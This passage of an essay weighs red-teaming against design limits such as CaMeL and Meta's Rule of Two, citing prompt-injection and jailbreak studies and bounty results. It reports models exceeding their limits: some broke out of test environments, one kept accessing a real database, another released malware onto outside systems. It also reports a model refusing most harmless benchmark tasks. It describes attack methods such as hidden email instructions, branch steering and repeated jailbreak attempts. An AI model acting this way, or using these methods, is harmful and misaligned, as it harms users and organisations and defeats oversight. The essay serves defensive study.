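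The finished GPT-5.6 gave in to only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but it had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. To see how it handled unfamiliar ones, Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept whole kinds of task, such as agentic coding, out of its robustness training. Its success rate on the held-back tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Some of the failures may be grading errors, but the training seems to have carried over only partly to new attacks. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

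GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set that people wrote for a 2025 competition. But those attacks could not adjust to GPT-5.6, so this is the sort of result Google DeepMind warned about.

Developers also disagree about who should look for new attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that human researchers "consistently outperform" automated systems at finding creative attacks. Eight months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red had broken GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from the same competition, while people had broken it in 13%. Automated attackers may have improved in that time, but the competition supplied the scenarios and goals, and Wallace and colleagues accept that people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

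### Making attacks cost more than they yield

A developer that can't close every hole can still try to make the remaining ones unprofitable. Google DeepMind gives this as its goal, and OpenAI likewise wants to "continuously raise the cost of exploitation". An attacker's expected profit from one method of attack is roughly

profit = *N*(*pV* − *c*) − *F*

where *F* is the cost of finding the method, *N* is the number of attempts before the developer closes the hole, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *V* is what a success is worth and *c* is the cost of an attempt. Testing removes the easy methods, which raises *F*. Training on the results lowers *p*, and a quick response lowers *N*.

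Suppose a thief spends $20,000 to find an injection that earns $50 each time it works, and can send it out for practically nothing. If it works on 10% of 10,000 attempts, the thief nets $30,000. If the developer's training has cut the success rate to 2%, the thief loses $10,000. The thief loses the same amount if the success rate stays at 10% but the developer fixes the vulnerability after 2,000 attempts. A thief who works this out in advance may give up or attack another company's agent instead.

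Researchers can estimate part of *F* by timing skilled attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) studies safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs or outputs for harmful material. One of its measures is the shortest time a red-teamer needed to find a vulnerability.

Sinha and colleagues find precedents in ordinary computing for living with known flaws for years. Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors that engineers have no general way to remove. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send internet traffic, is insecure by design but too widely used to replace. In both cases, the industry blocks the exploits it knows about, makes new ones harder to develop and adds other layers of defence. But Sinha and colleagues point out that AI systems aren't yet locked into insecure designs as the internet is, so developers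 still have time to choose better ones.

The economic argument is weakest when a single success is worth a lot. If a company's merger plans are worth $1 million to a rival, one attempt with a 2% chance of success earns back the $20,000 on average. Someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon may not care about profit.

The cost of an attack can also fall. OpenAI expects its automated attackers to get better as its models do, and outsiders will have better models too. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that attackers can't use the skills GPT-Red learned, but they can try to build something similar. Success rates alone can't show whether testing raises the cost of an attack faster than better models lower it, because they leave out what the attacker spent.

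### How much the companies claim for testing

Most people who make this case call testing one layer of defence among several. Google (2025) lists red-teaming as part of "defense in depth", the use of several protections so that an attack that gets past one may still fail at another. Google DeepMind calls automated red-teaming "a core part" of its strategy.

Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from. Google gathers new attacks from its human and automated red teams, a bug bounty and public sources. Its staff reproduce each attack, check for duplicates and enter it in a central catalogue, and software then generates variations for training and testing. Retraining takes time, so engineers can block an urgent threat sooner by changing a setting. They measure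 each improvement by simulating attacks with and without the new defence. Google's internal catalogue does for the company some of what a shared register might do for everyone.

Safeguards outside the model can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks. In tests of Anthropic's browser extension that allowed an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 by itself, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic says that even 1% is a meaningful risk and that "No browser agent is immune to prompt injection".

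OpenAI comes closest to claiming that repeated testing is the main defence. It presents the Atlas loop as central to building an agent that users can trust like a security-aware colleague. Its GPT-Red announcement describes a cycle in which each generation of models produces better attackers, which make the next generation more robust. But OpenAI also says it will use GPT-Red alongside human testers, layered safeguards and monitoring. Fortune (2025) reported that when Atlas launched, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, listed rapid response together with a logged-out mode and a mode that keeps users watching the agent on sensitive sites. In March 2026 OpenAI added that developers should design agents to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

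The stronger claim is easier to defend if "testing" means the whole loop, including the repairs. Filters, monitors and approval steps all have weaknesses that someone has to find. The invented email company added its approval step only after a tester's calendar attack had worked. Testing would then be the main defence because the others depend on it to stay useful. The argument is weaker for hard limits on what an agent can do. An email assistant that has no way to send money can't be made to send it to a thief, even by an attack that no tester has thought of.

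## The case for limiting what a system can do instead of relying on testing

Critics of repeated testing argue that it can reveal holes in a system but can't prove that none are left, however many attacks fail. An attacker needs only one hole, so the defender has to close them all. These critics would rather assume that some attacks will get through, and build the system so that those attacks can't achieve much.

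A model that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 tasks containing prompt injections on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and none of the attacks succeeded. Allowing for chance, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 10,000 emails containing such injections would succeed about 40 times. This upper limit applies only to attacks like those in the benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence of general robustness, because adaptive red-teamers have broken every leading model they evaluated.

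Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", thinks that "99% is a failing grade" in application security, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%. Willison (2025) points out in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that websites would be hacked almost at once if their defences against SQL injection failed 1% of the time. Developers hope to make attacks unprofitable, but this is little use against someone who needs to succeed only once.

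### An easily confused deputy

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reaches a similar conclusion from the way language models work. They can't separate commands from other text as a database can, so he compares them to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and wants designers to plan for attacks that succeed.

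In practice this means putting more effort into deterministic safeguards, ordinary code that blocks an action whatever the model outputs, and less into keeping malicious text away from the model. David C likes a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and another programmer: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails you can't search your inbox, so a model reading that email shouldn't be able to either. If a business can't tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks a language model may be the wrong tool.

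Companies are now adding language models to most of their applications, and he also expects a wave of attacks like the one with SQL injection if they don't design for prompt injection from the start. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after people first described them, by which time websites everywhere depended on SQL databases. Better defaults arrived only after years of breaches.

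Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can meet this standard, so they propose more limited agents. In the most restrictive design, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. Nothing in a web page or an email can hijack such an agent, but it can do little more than match a user's request to an action on the list.

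### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tries to keep more of a system's usefulness. It builds on a proposal in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) to divide the work between two models, so that the model that can act never reads anything a stranger wrote.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. Willison's explanation of CaMeL, together with the fuller account from Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, gives roughly this sequence:

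1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and must return something in the form of an email address.
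4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. The address came out of an email, so it counts as untrusted too.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy, such as "send only to trusted recipients". If the address is unfamiliar, it can ask the user.

Now suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a thief. The quarantined model may follow it, but it can't forward anything, and the program has no forwarding step. The most the model can do is return the thief's address in place of Bob's. The DeepMind researchers noticed that this would have defeated Willison's 2023 design. The tags and policies are meant to catch the substitution. The protection doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack.

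The guarantee protects the agent's choice of actions much better than the text it writes. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, an injection in a calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can still rewrite the message, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out. Programs can also contain branches, such as "if the meeting has moved, write to everyone", and false data can make the program take the wrong one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer, calls this "branch steering". Plans for those agents needed about ten times as many tool calls and branches as plans for simpler agents, which gives an attacker more branches to target.

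Another gap appears when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a group of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both ignored the instruction, but the agent in charge pasted the summary, which still contained it, into a request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by sending untrusted data between agents through a separate channel.

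CaMeL also makes agents worse at their tasks, because the privileged model has to write a program to handle information it hasn't seen. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as performing comparably to an unprotected agent on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a much larger drop in performance on a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. The success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Their extra channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average.

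In security tests that included groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with it and never with the extra channel. Nearly all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models. Against the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, attacks succeeded 1.5% and 0% of the time without CaMeL. A company using one of those models would lose a noticeable amount of usefulness for a security gain that barely shows up on this benchmark. CaMeL's supporters would say that the gain lies in stopping attacks that aren't in any benchmark yet, which is reasonable but hard to measure.

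Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he struggles with such rules himself. If the policies are too strict, the assistant asks for permission so often that people start saying yes without reading the question. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it, so a long job can run almost to the end before a policy stops it. Their extension checks the whole program against the policies before it starts, and has the privileged model repair any plan that breaks them.

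### The Rule of Two and an email assistant

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) needs no special interpreter. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy input;
- [B] it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- [C] it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

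An attacker can use a malicious instruction to steal private data only if the agent can read the instruction, access the data and send it out. Meta would let an agent have all three abilities only under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

The hypothetical email assistant that a tester fooled with a calendar invitation has all three properties. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give some typical requests for such an assistant: summarise a project's status, tell regular collaborators about a holiday, and look up the information needed to answer an email. The features the customer loses depend on which property the company removes.

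Without [A], the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, so the stranger's invitation never reaches the model. The holiday notice still works, and the project summary probably does too. But the assistant can't answer a new client, whose email may be the most important one that day. The protection is also imperfect, since a trusted colleague can forward a stranger's email.

Without [B], it can't see the inbox, and there is no email assistant left to speak of. Meta suggests this configuration for test environments.

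Without [C], the assistant can read everything and write drafts, but it sends messages only to trusted recipients or after someone approves them. It can still handle all three requests as long as the customer is around to check the drafts. It can't be left to answer clients overnight. Checking is easy enough at a desk, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that it is much harder through a voice interface. They also object to treating the customer's coworkers as safe recipients, because an attacker might use the assistant to ask one of them to approve something dangerous. Even a careful customer could miss private data hidden in a draft as invisible characters.

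The company's repair, asking the customer before the assistant writes to a new address, comes close to removing [C]. If the company had followed the Rule of Two from the beginning, it would have had that protection before anyone thought of calendar invitations. The rule would not have helped with the two Annas, though. Meta says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or less serious results of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer.

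Meta also accepts that some popular uses won't fit, particularly agents that work in the background, where a person can't easily approve each step. It hopes that other AI systems might eventually supervise these agents. Security would then depend again on a model's judgement, which the company could check only by testing.

Jailbreaks are a bigger gap in the case for limits. When a user gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, the harm is in the explanation itself, so taking away the chatbot's tools doesn't prevent it. Developers still depend on trained refusals and safeguard classifiers to stop jailbreaks, and they have to attack those defenses to find out how well they work.

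Few developers see limiting a system and testing it as alternatives. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to keep agents' tasks within permitted bounds, because a valid credential doesn't determine which actions an agent may take.

### "Security theater"

Other critics mainly object to how companies carry out red-teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises on early models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, along with 104 research papers. Many of the exercises had vague goals, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. Some testers with little time kept returning to the behaviour that was easiest to provoke, so they may not have tried harder attacks. Companies published examples of the harmful behaviour for only half the exercises, and none gave the full cost of the work.

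All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision to hold back the model. Feffer and colleagues suspect that a company's own testers may never recommend holding a model back because they have conflicts of interest, while outsiders who might recommend it usually lack the power to make it happen. The research focused more on risks that people disagree about, such as offensive language, and 69 of the 104 papers studied only those. Another 19 studied only risks that nearly everyone wants to prevent, such as leaks of private data.

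Feffer and colleagues say that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. They accept that companies may be using red-teaming effectively in private. They also found that, in every case, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods had apparently missed.

Some of these complaints are out of date, since developers publish more numbers than they did in 2023 and have given a few evaluators the right to publish. But developers still choose most of their testers and keep many results private.

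The organisers of DEF CON released their first *Hackers' Almanack* in February 2025, just before political leaders and AI executives met in Paris, according to Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025). In its chapter on AI, titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", the organisers argue that "a collection of great hacks has not resulted in systems being made secure", and call for products that are secure by design instead of endless rounds of "penetrate and patch".

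Sven Cattell, who runs the conference's AI Village and co-wrote *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, supplied most of the argument. He says developers don't properly document what their models are supposed to do, so outsiders can't test whether the models do it. He also says even the largest companies can't afford to build and maintain the data needed to cover every use. He draws partly on his experience running public exercises. In the 2024 exercise, nearly 500 people took part and 48 earned bounties, and the top earner had never heard of model evaluations.

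Cattell's conclusion is milder than the chapter's title. He wants more outsiders to report flaws, through a system that would help unify AI security somewhat as CVE did for software. He also says the goal of AI security is to make any break "expensive and short lived". Google DeepMind and OpenAI defend repeated testing in almost the same way.

Practitioners have conceded some of this. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's red team acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about its field and answers it with examples from its own work, such as the flaw in a video-processing product. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) defends red-teaming as one small part of a fuller set of tools, and agrees that current efforts focus too narrowly on technical vulnerabilities in models.

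The history of CaMeL is a better defence of red-teaming than either of these. The DeepMind researchers found the hole in Willison's design by working out how an attacker would get around it, and Peters-Gill and colleagues later did the same to CaMeL. Even a proof about a design rests on assumptions about how people will use it, and attacking the design is a good way to find out which of those assumptions are wrong.

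### When the test itself goes wrong

A test is useful only if the model behaves roughly as it would in ordinary use. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in their benchmark, even with no attack present. They suspect the model associated the setting with prompt-injection tests and so behaved more cautiously, though they did not check this. If they are right, the low success rate of attacks on Fable 5 is hard to interpret. An attacker can't hijack a task the model has refused to start, and the model may behave less cautiously in a real inbox.

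The opposite mistake, taking the real world for a test, caused more harm in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations while attempting hacking exercises. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time of the report, and neither had noticed the access.

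Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the contractor that supplied the test environment left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data and continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, reasoned that it was not, and released malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees a hint of progress because the newest model behaved best, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

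Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That may be right, but the risk comes partly from how such tests work. Evaluators want to know the most a model can do, so they give it a hacking task and switch off the safeguards that protect the public version. Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked what happened. Without them, the main protection was the test environment, and Anthropic now says such environments need the same security standards as any other system its models run in.

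People who favour limits over testing can fairly cite Anthropic's case, which relied on a sentence in a prompt instead of a disconnected cable. OpenAI's case fits their argument less well, because its environment was isolated and the models still got out through a previously unknown software vulnerability.

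## Does repeated testing make deployed systems harder to attack?

Attackers who fail can usually try again. By the formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, a 1% chance of success per attempt (*p*) becomes about a 63% chance of at least one success over 100 independent attempts (*k*). To keep that overall chance to 1%, a developer needs to reduce *p* to about 0.01%.

Real attempts are rarely independent, and an experiment from January 2025 shows how much this can matter. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how staff at CAISI, the US testing centre, tried to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the worst was to steal the user's largest files, delete them and demand a ransom. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt and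 80% with 25. If every attempt had had the same independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded.

The formula was wrong because the 57% was an average over very different cases. Suppose an attack always works in half of all situations and never works in the other half. Its success rate is 50% on the first attempt and still 50% after a thousand. Repeating an attack helps the attacker only in situations where it works sometimes but not always.

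Best-of-N, an attack from late 2024, showed a similar pattern over much longer runs. It resubmits the same request with small random changes, and its success rate kept climbing as the number of tries went into the thousands. But the rate climbed roughly along a power law, much more slowly than the formula predicts for a single fixed *p*. This is what we'd expect if some requests get through after a few tries and others take thousands. The models in those tests are now old, so the success rates are out of date, but the shape of the curve is still a reason to distrust any test that stops after ten attempts.

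### Two large competitions

Attackers do better if they change the attack instead of repeating it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Nearly 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. They got the agents to break their policies more than 62,000 times.

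The organisers then selected 4,700 of the attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their policies in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, the figure approached 100% for most models. For a model that starts at 20%, the formula gives 89% after ten attempts, which is a reasonable estimate, probably because people had written the attacks in many different ways. Since the organisers chose attacks that had already worked somewhere, an attacker starting from nothing would do worse.

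The competition also has two very different overall success rates. Roughly 3.4% of the about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, but the published average is 12.7% because it counts successes per user session, and one session could presumably contain several attempts. Per session, indirect prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. A developer could make its system look half or twice as secure by changing what it counts as an attempt.

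Every model failed in every kind of scenario at least once, but we can't tell from a single competition whether repeated testing had helped. The nearest thing to evidence is a comparison of models by release date and capability. As of spring 2025, newer and more capable models were at most slightly harder to attack, and some pairs of similarly capable models differed greatly in security.

Gray Swan later held a competition in which attackers had to hijack an agent through indirect injections and hide this from the user. Dziemian (2026), who works on these competitions, counts 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, each of which was hijacked at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models. Something developers did must explain those differences,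 but we can't tell from a ranking whether it was more testing, better training data or an extra filter. We also can't find a trend by comparing the two competitions, because the models, goals and participants all changed.

### Old attacks stop working first

When a developer says that testing has made its system more secure, it could mean that known attacks succeed less often, that new ones are harder to find, or that attackers are harming fewer people. A fix can block a known attack while leaving new ones just as easy to find, and the number of people harmed also depends on how many attackers there are.

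Google DeepMind compared the success rates of known and new attacks on its own models. It trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful prompt injections, along with examples of the correct response. It then replayed attacks developed against the previous model, Gemini 2.0, using tools that were not in the training data. The success rate of these old attacks fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5.

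Then the staff ran their automated attackers again and let them adapt to Gemini 2.5. Each attacker had to produce a piece of text that would make the model leak private data, such as a passport number, across many different conversations. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* gives the success rate of the best text that each method found:

| Method and route | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
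|---|---|---|
| Tree search, email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Tree search, calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Attacker with a critic, email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Attacker with a critic, calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random tokens, email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Random tokens, calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

The training also helped the model resist new attacks. Their success rates fell by about 47 percentage points on average, including on the calendar route, which the training data had left out. The method that added random tokens became nearly useless. But an attacker can choose the most effective method, and on the calendar route that method still worked almost every time. As Google DeepMind's researchers say, they would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Gemini 2.5 if they had only replayed the old attacks.

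These tests used the model alone in a controlled setting, without the other protections that surround the public version. Adding a simple warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, reduced the 94.6% to 6.2%. A product might not be able to use that warning, though, because people sometimes want their assistant to share private information, such as sending a passport number to a travel agent.

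CAISI's experiment of January 2025 had a similar result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than the previous version, and the strongest of those attacks succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK institute then developed new attacks against this particular model, using one set of office tasks, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments, so an attacker might not need to know much about the victim's set-up.

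In both cases the developer had improved the model, but someone with a few days or a lot of computing power could still restore most of the attacks' earlier success rate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each defence with methods fitted to it, including automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 participants, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

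I'm wary of taking this as proof that testing doesn't work.

The original papers had mostly tested their defences against fixed sets of old attacks or with generic methods on a small budget. Nobody had put the defences through several rounds of attack and repair. The result is therefore evidence against relying on a single easy test, and for the adaptive testing that Google DeepMind and OpenAI now run. Nasr and colleagues also attacked each defence separately, whereas a company would normally combine several.

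The study by Nasr and colleagues does not establish how hard the attacks were. They wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how much effort it took to break, so they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, as security researchers usually do. They would count a defence as broken even if breaking it took a day's work on a cluster of computers, but such a defence might still stop most of the people who would otherwise attack a shopping assistant.

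### How much work a new attack takes

Researchers have measured an attacker's work in queries, hours and dollars, and the results are less consistent than the success rates.

Google DeepMind's figures give little sign that its training made the best attack take more work to find. Tree search needed 4,320 queries to find its best calendar attack on Gemini 2.0 but only 2,160 on Gemini 2.5, with nearly the same success rate. The critic method, attacking through email, needed more queries on Gemini 2.5 (1,560, up from 540) and found a weaker attack. These counts come from a small number of runs and could easily differ in a repeat. Google DeepMind put the cost of a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 at less than $10.

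Anthropic has the longest series of measurements of human effort, from its work on safeguard classifiers. In the first paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two classifiers, one to screen what users type and one to screen what the model writes, on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic then invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak that would get ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons answered, and offered up to $15,000.

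Of those people, 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimated their total effort from usage logs at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). No participant got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One person seemed to have done so, but staff found that a software error was letting up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Because the classifier itself had worked, the error is a good argument for testing the whole system.

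Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for a universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would also expose a worrying gap. Anthropic's reasoning is that a novice trying to make a weapon needs reliable help with many separate steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong. This makes sense for weapons programmes, but it would be a bad standard for requests where a single answer does the damage. The prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical, and refusing that much makes a system easier to defend.

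In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public challenge with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, so if Anthropic had ended the challenge then, it could have reported that no one had succeeded. Four participants passed all eight on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another to be a borderline case.

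### Four versions of a classifier

Anthropic kept attacking the classifiers after the challenge and found two classes of attack that got past them. It then replaced the design with a single classifier that reads the model's answer together with the user's question, and later reduced the compute needed by sending only suspicious conversations to the more compute-intensive classifier. Defenders of repeated testing have this kind of cycle in mind, and figures are available for each stage.

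*Constitutional Classifiers++* counts "high-risk" vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers put very different amounts of work into each version, so the versions are best compared by vulnerabilities per million queries.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Real traffic refused |
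|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap screen, then full classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The rate fell by almost three-quarters from the first version to the last, without Anthropic refusing more of its customers' questions. The production version also cost much less to run.

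However, the counts are very small. If the new system were no better than the first version, 198,000 queries would be expected to reveal about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The first version's rate is also uncertain, which weakens the comparison further. All three later versions did better than the first, so there probably was an improvement, but its size is uncertain.

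The time attacks took is even harder to interpret, because it didn't consistently increase after each repair. Four people found universal jailbreaks for the first version, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. One person found a universal jailbreak for the single classifier after 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the third version took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the production version took 30.

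The classifier versions also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and bounty terms for the third version. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for that version, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. A bounty measures what its participants can do for the money on offer, and better-equipped attackers may do more.

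A jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse. Anthropic tried two attacks of the kind that had beaten the first version on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Anthropic doesn't find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better one might reduce accuracy less.

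### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, reports how long AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for the second.

The experts took 10 minutes to find and apply a vulnerability in the first system that was already public. The second system took longer because the old attack no longer worked and they had to develop a new jailbreak. The experts had presumably become more skilled between the tests, so the real difference between the systems may be more than 40-fold. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its own staff.

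But this compares only two systems, and AISI doesn't name them or say whether they came from the same developer. AISI chose biology, one of the most heavily defended subjects, and found much less progress in other areas. Some recent systems could still be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and its experts found another in GPT-5.5 in 2026.

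A well-funded group could also pay for seven hours of an expert's time many times over, and software may reduce the need for experts. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, a computer might complete overnight an attack that once took a specialist a working day, and the developer's lead over attackers would shrink even if its own system stayed the same.

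Extra layers of defence seem to hinder attackers with ordinary skills. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 217 active participants. About 98% of them completed the introductory task, which had a simple safeguard, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several. The organisers designed the last task to be hard, and some people may have run out of time or interest. Still, a defence that about two-thirds of participants didn't beat in ten days would save a small company a lot of trouble.

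AISI thinks the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into building, testing and deploying them. It found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). This is probably the best evidence that developers' work makes new attacks harder to find, but it doesn't isolate the effect of testing, because the better-defended systems had extra monitoring and different safety training as well as more red-teaming.

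An experiment could separate them. A developer would give two teams identical copies of a model, with the same safeguards and the same budget for improving them. One team would spend part of its budget on finding new attacks and fixing the vulnerabilities they exposed, while the other would have only a fixed set of old attacks. New red-teamers, who didn't know which copy was which, would then attack both, and the developer would record how long each successful attack took. The experiment would need enough red-teamers to find dozens of vulnerabilities, since one or two would leave the same doubt as in Anthropic's series.

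### Attacks on real users

None of these studies counts successful attacks on the people who use AI systems. They use simulated inboxes, invented passport numbers and lists of forbidden questions, and most of the attackers are researchers or contestants. That is a sensible way to test a system before anyone gets hurt, but the results are weak evidence of how many real incidents occur.

Real attackers have some disadvantages that contestants don't. In Anthropic's challenge, an automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, but someone trying to make a chemical weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged for the whole week. In ordinary use, it could investigate an account that repeatedly triggered them and fix the weakness. AISI similarly notes about its own figures that a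 model may comply with a forbidden request but give an answer that is wrong or that a novice couldn't use.

Criminals can keep attacking an agent for as long as it is profitable and don't have to tell the developer about the vulnerabilities they find. If they switch from a well-tested agent to another company's, the first agent's users benefit, but the total number of victims may stay the same.

The number of incidents also depends on how much people use these systems. Suppose testing helps a developer halve the success rate of injections while the number of agents reading strangers' emails grows fivefold. If attackers send each agent as many injections as before, there will be two and a half times as many successful attacks. Incident counts would suggest that the problem was getting worse, even though there would have been twice as many successful attacks without the testing.

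Attacks are difficult to count. The 2026 competition rewarded attackers for hijacking an agent without the user noticing, and Dziemian reports that they succeeded with every model. A user who doesn't notice that an assistant has forwarded a document to a stranger won't report it. The developer may not notice either, particularly if it looks for attacks with the same software that failed to block them. A fall in reported attacks could mean that defences have improved or that attackers have become better at hiding.

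A developer could get a much better answer by releasing a security update to a randomly chosen group of users in the first week and to the rest in the second. It would look for successful attacks in both groups with a method that plays no part in the defence, such as checking afterwards whether data had gone to addresses the user never approved. Investigators would confirm each case without knowing which version the user had.

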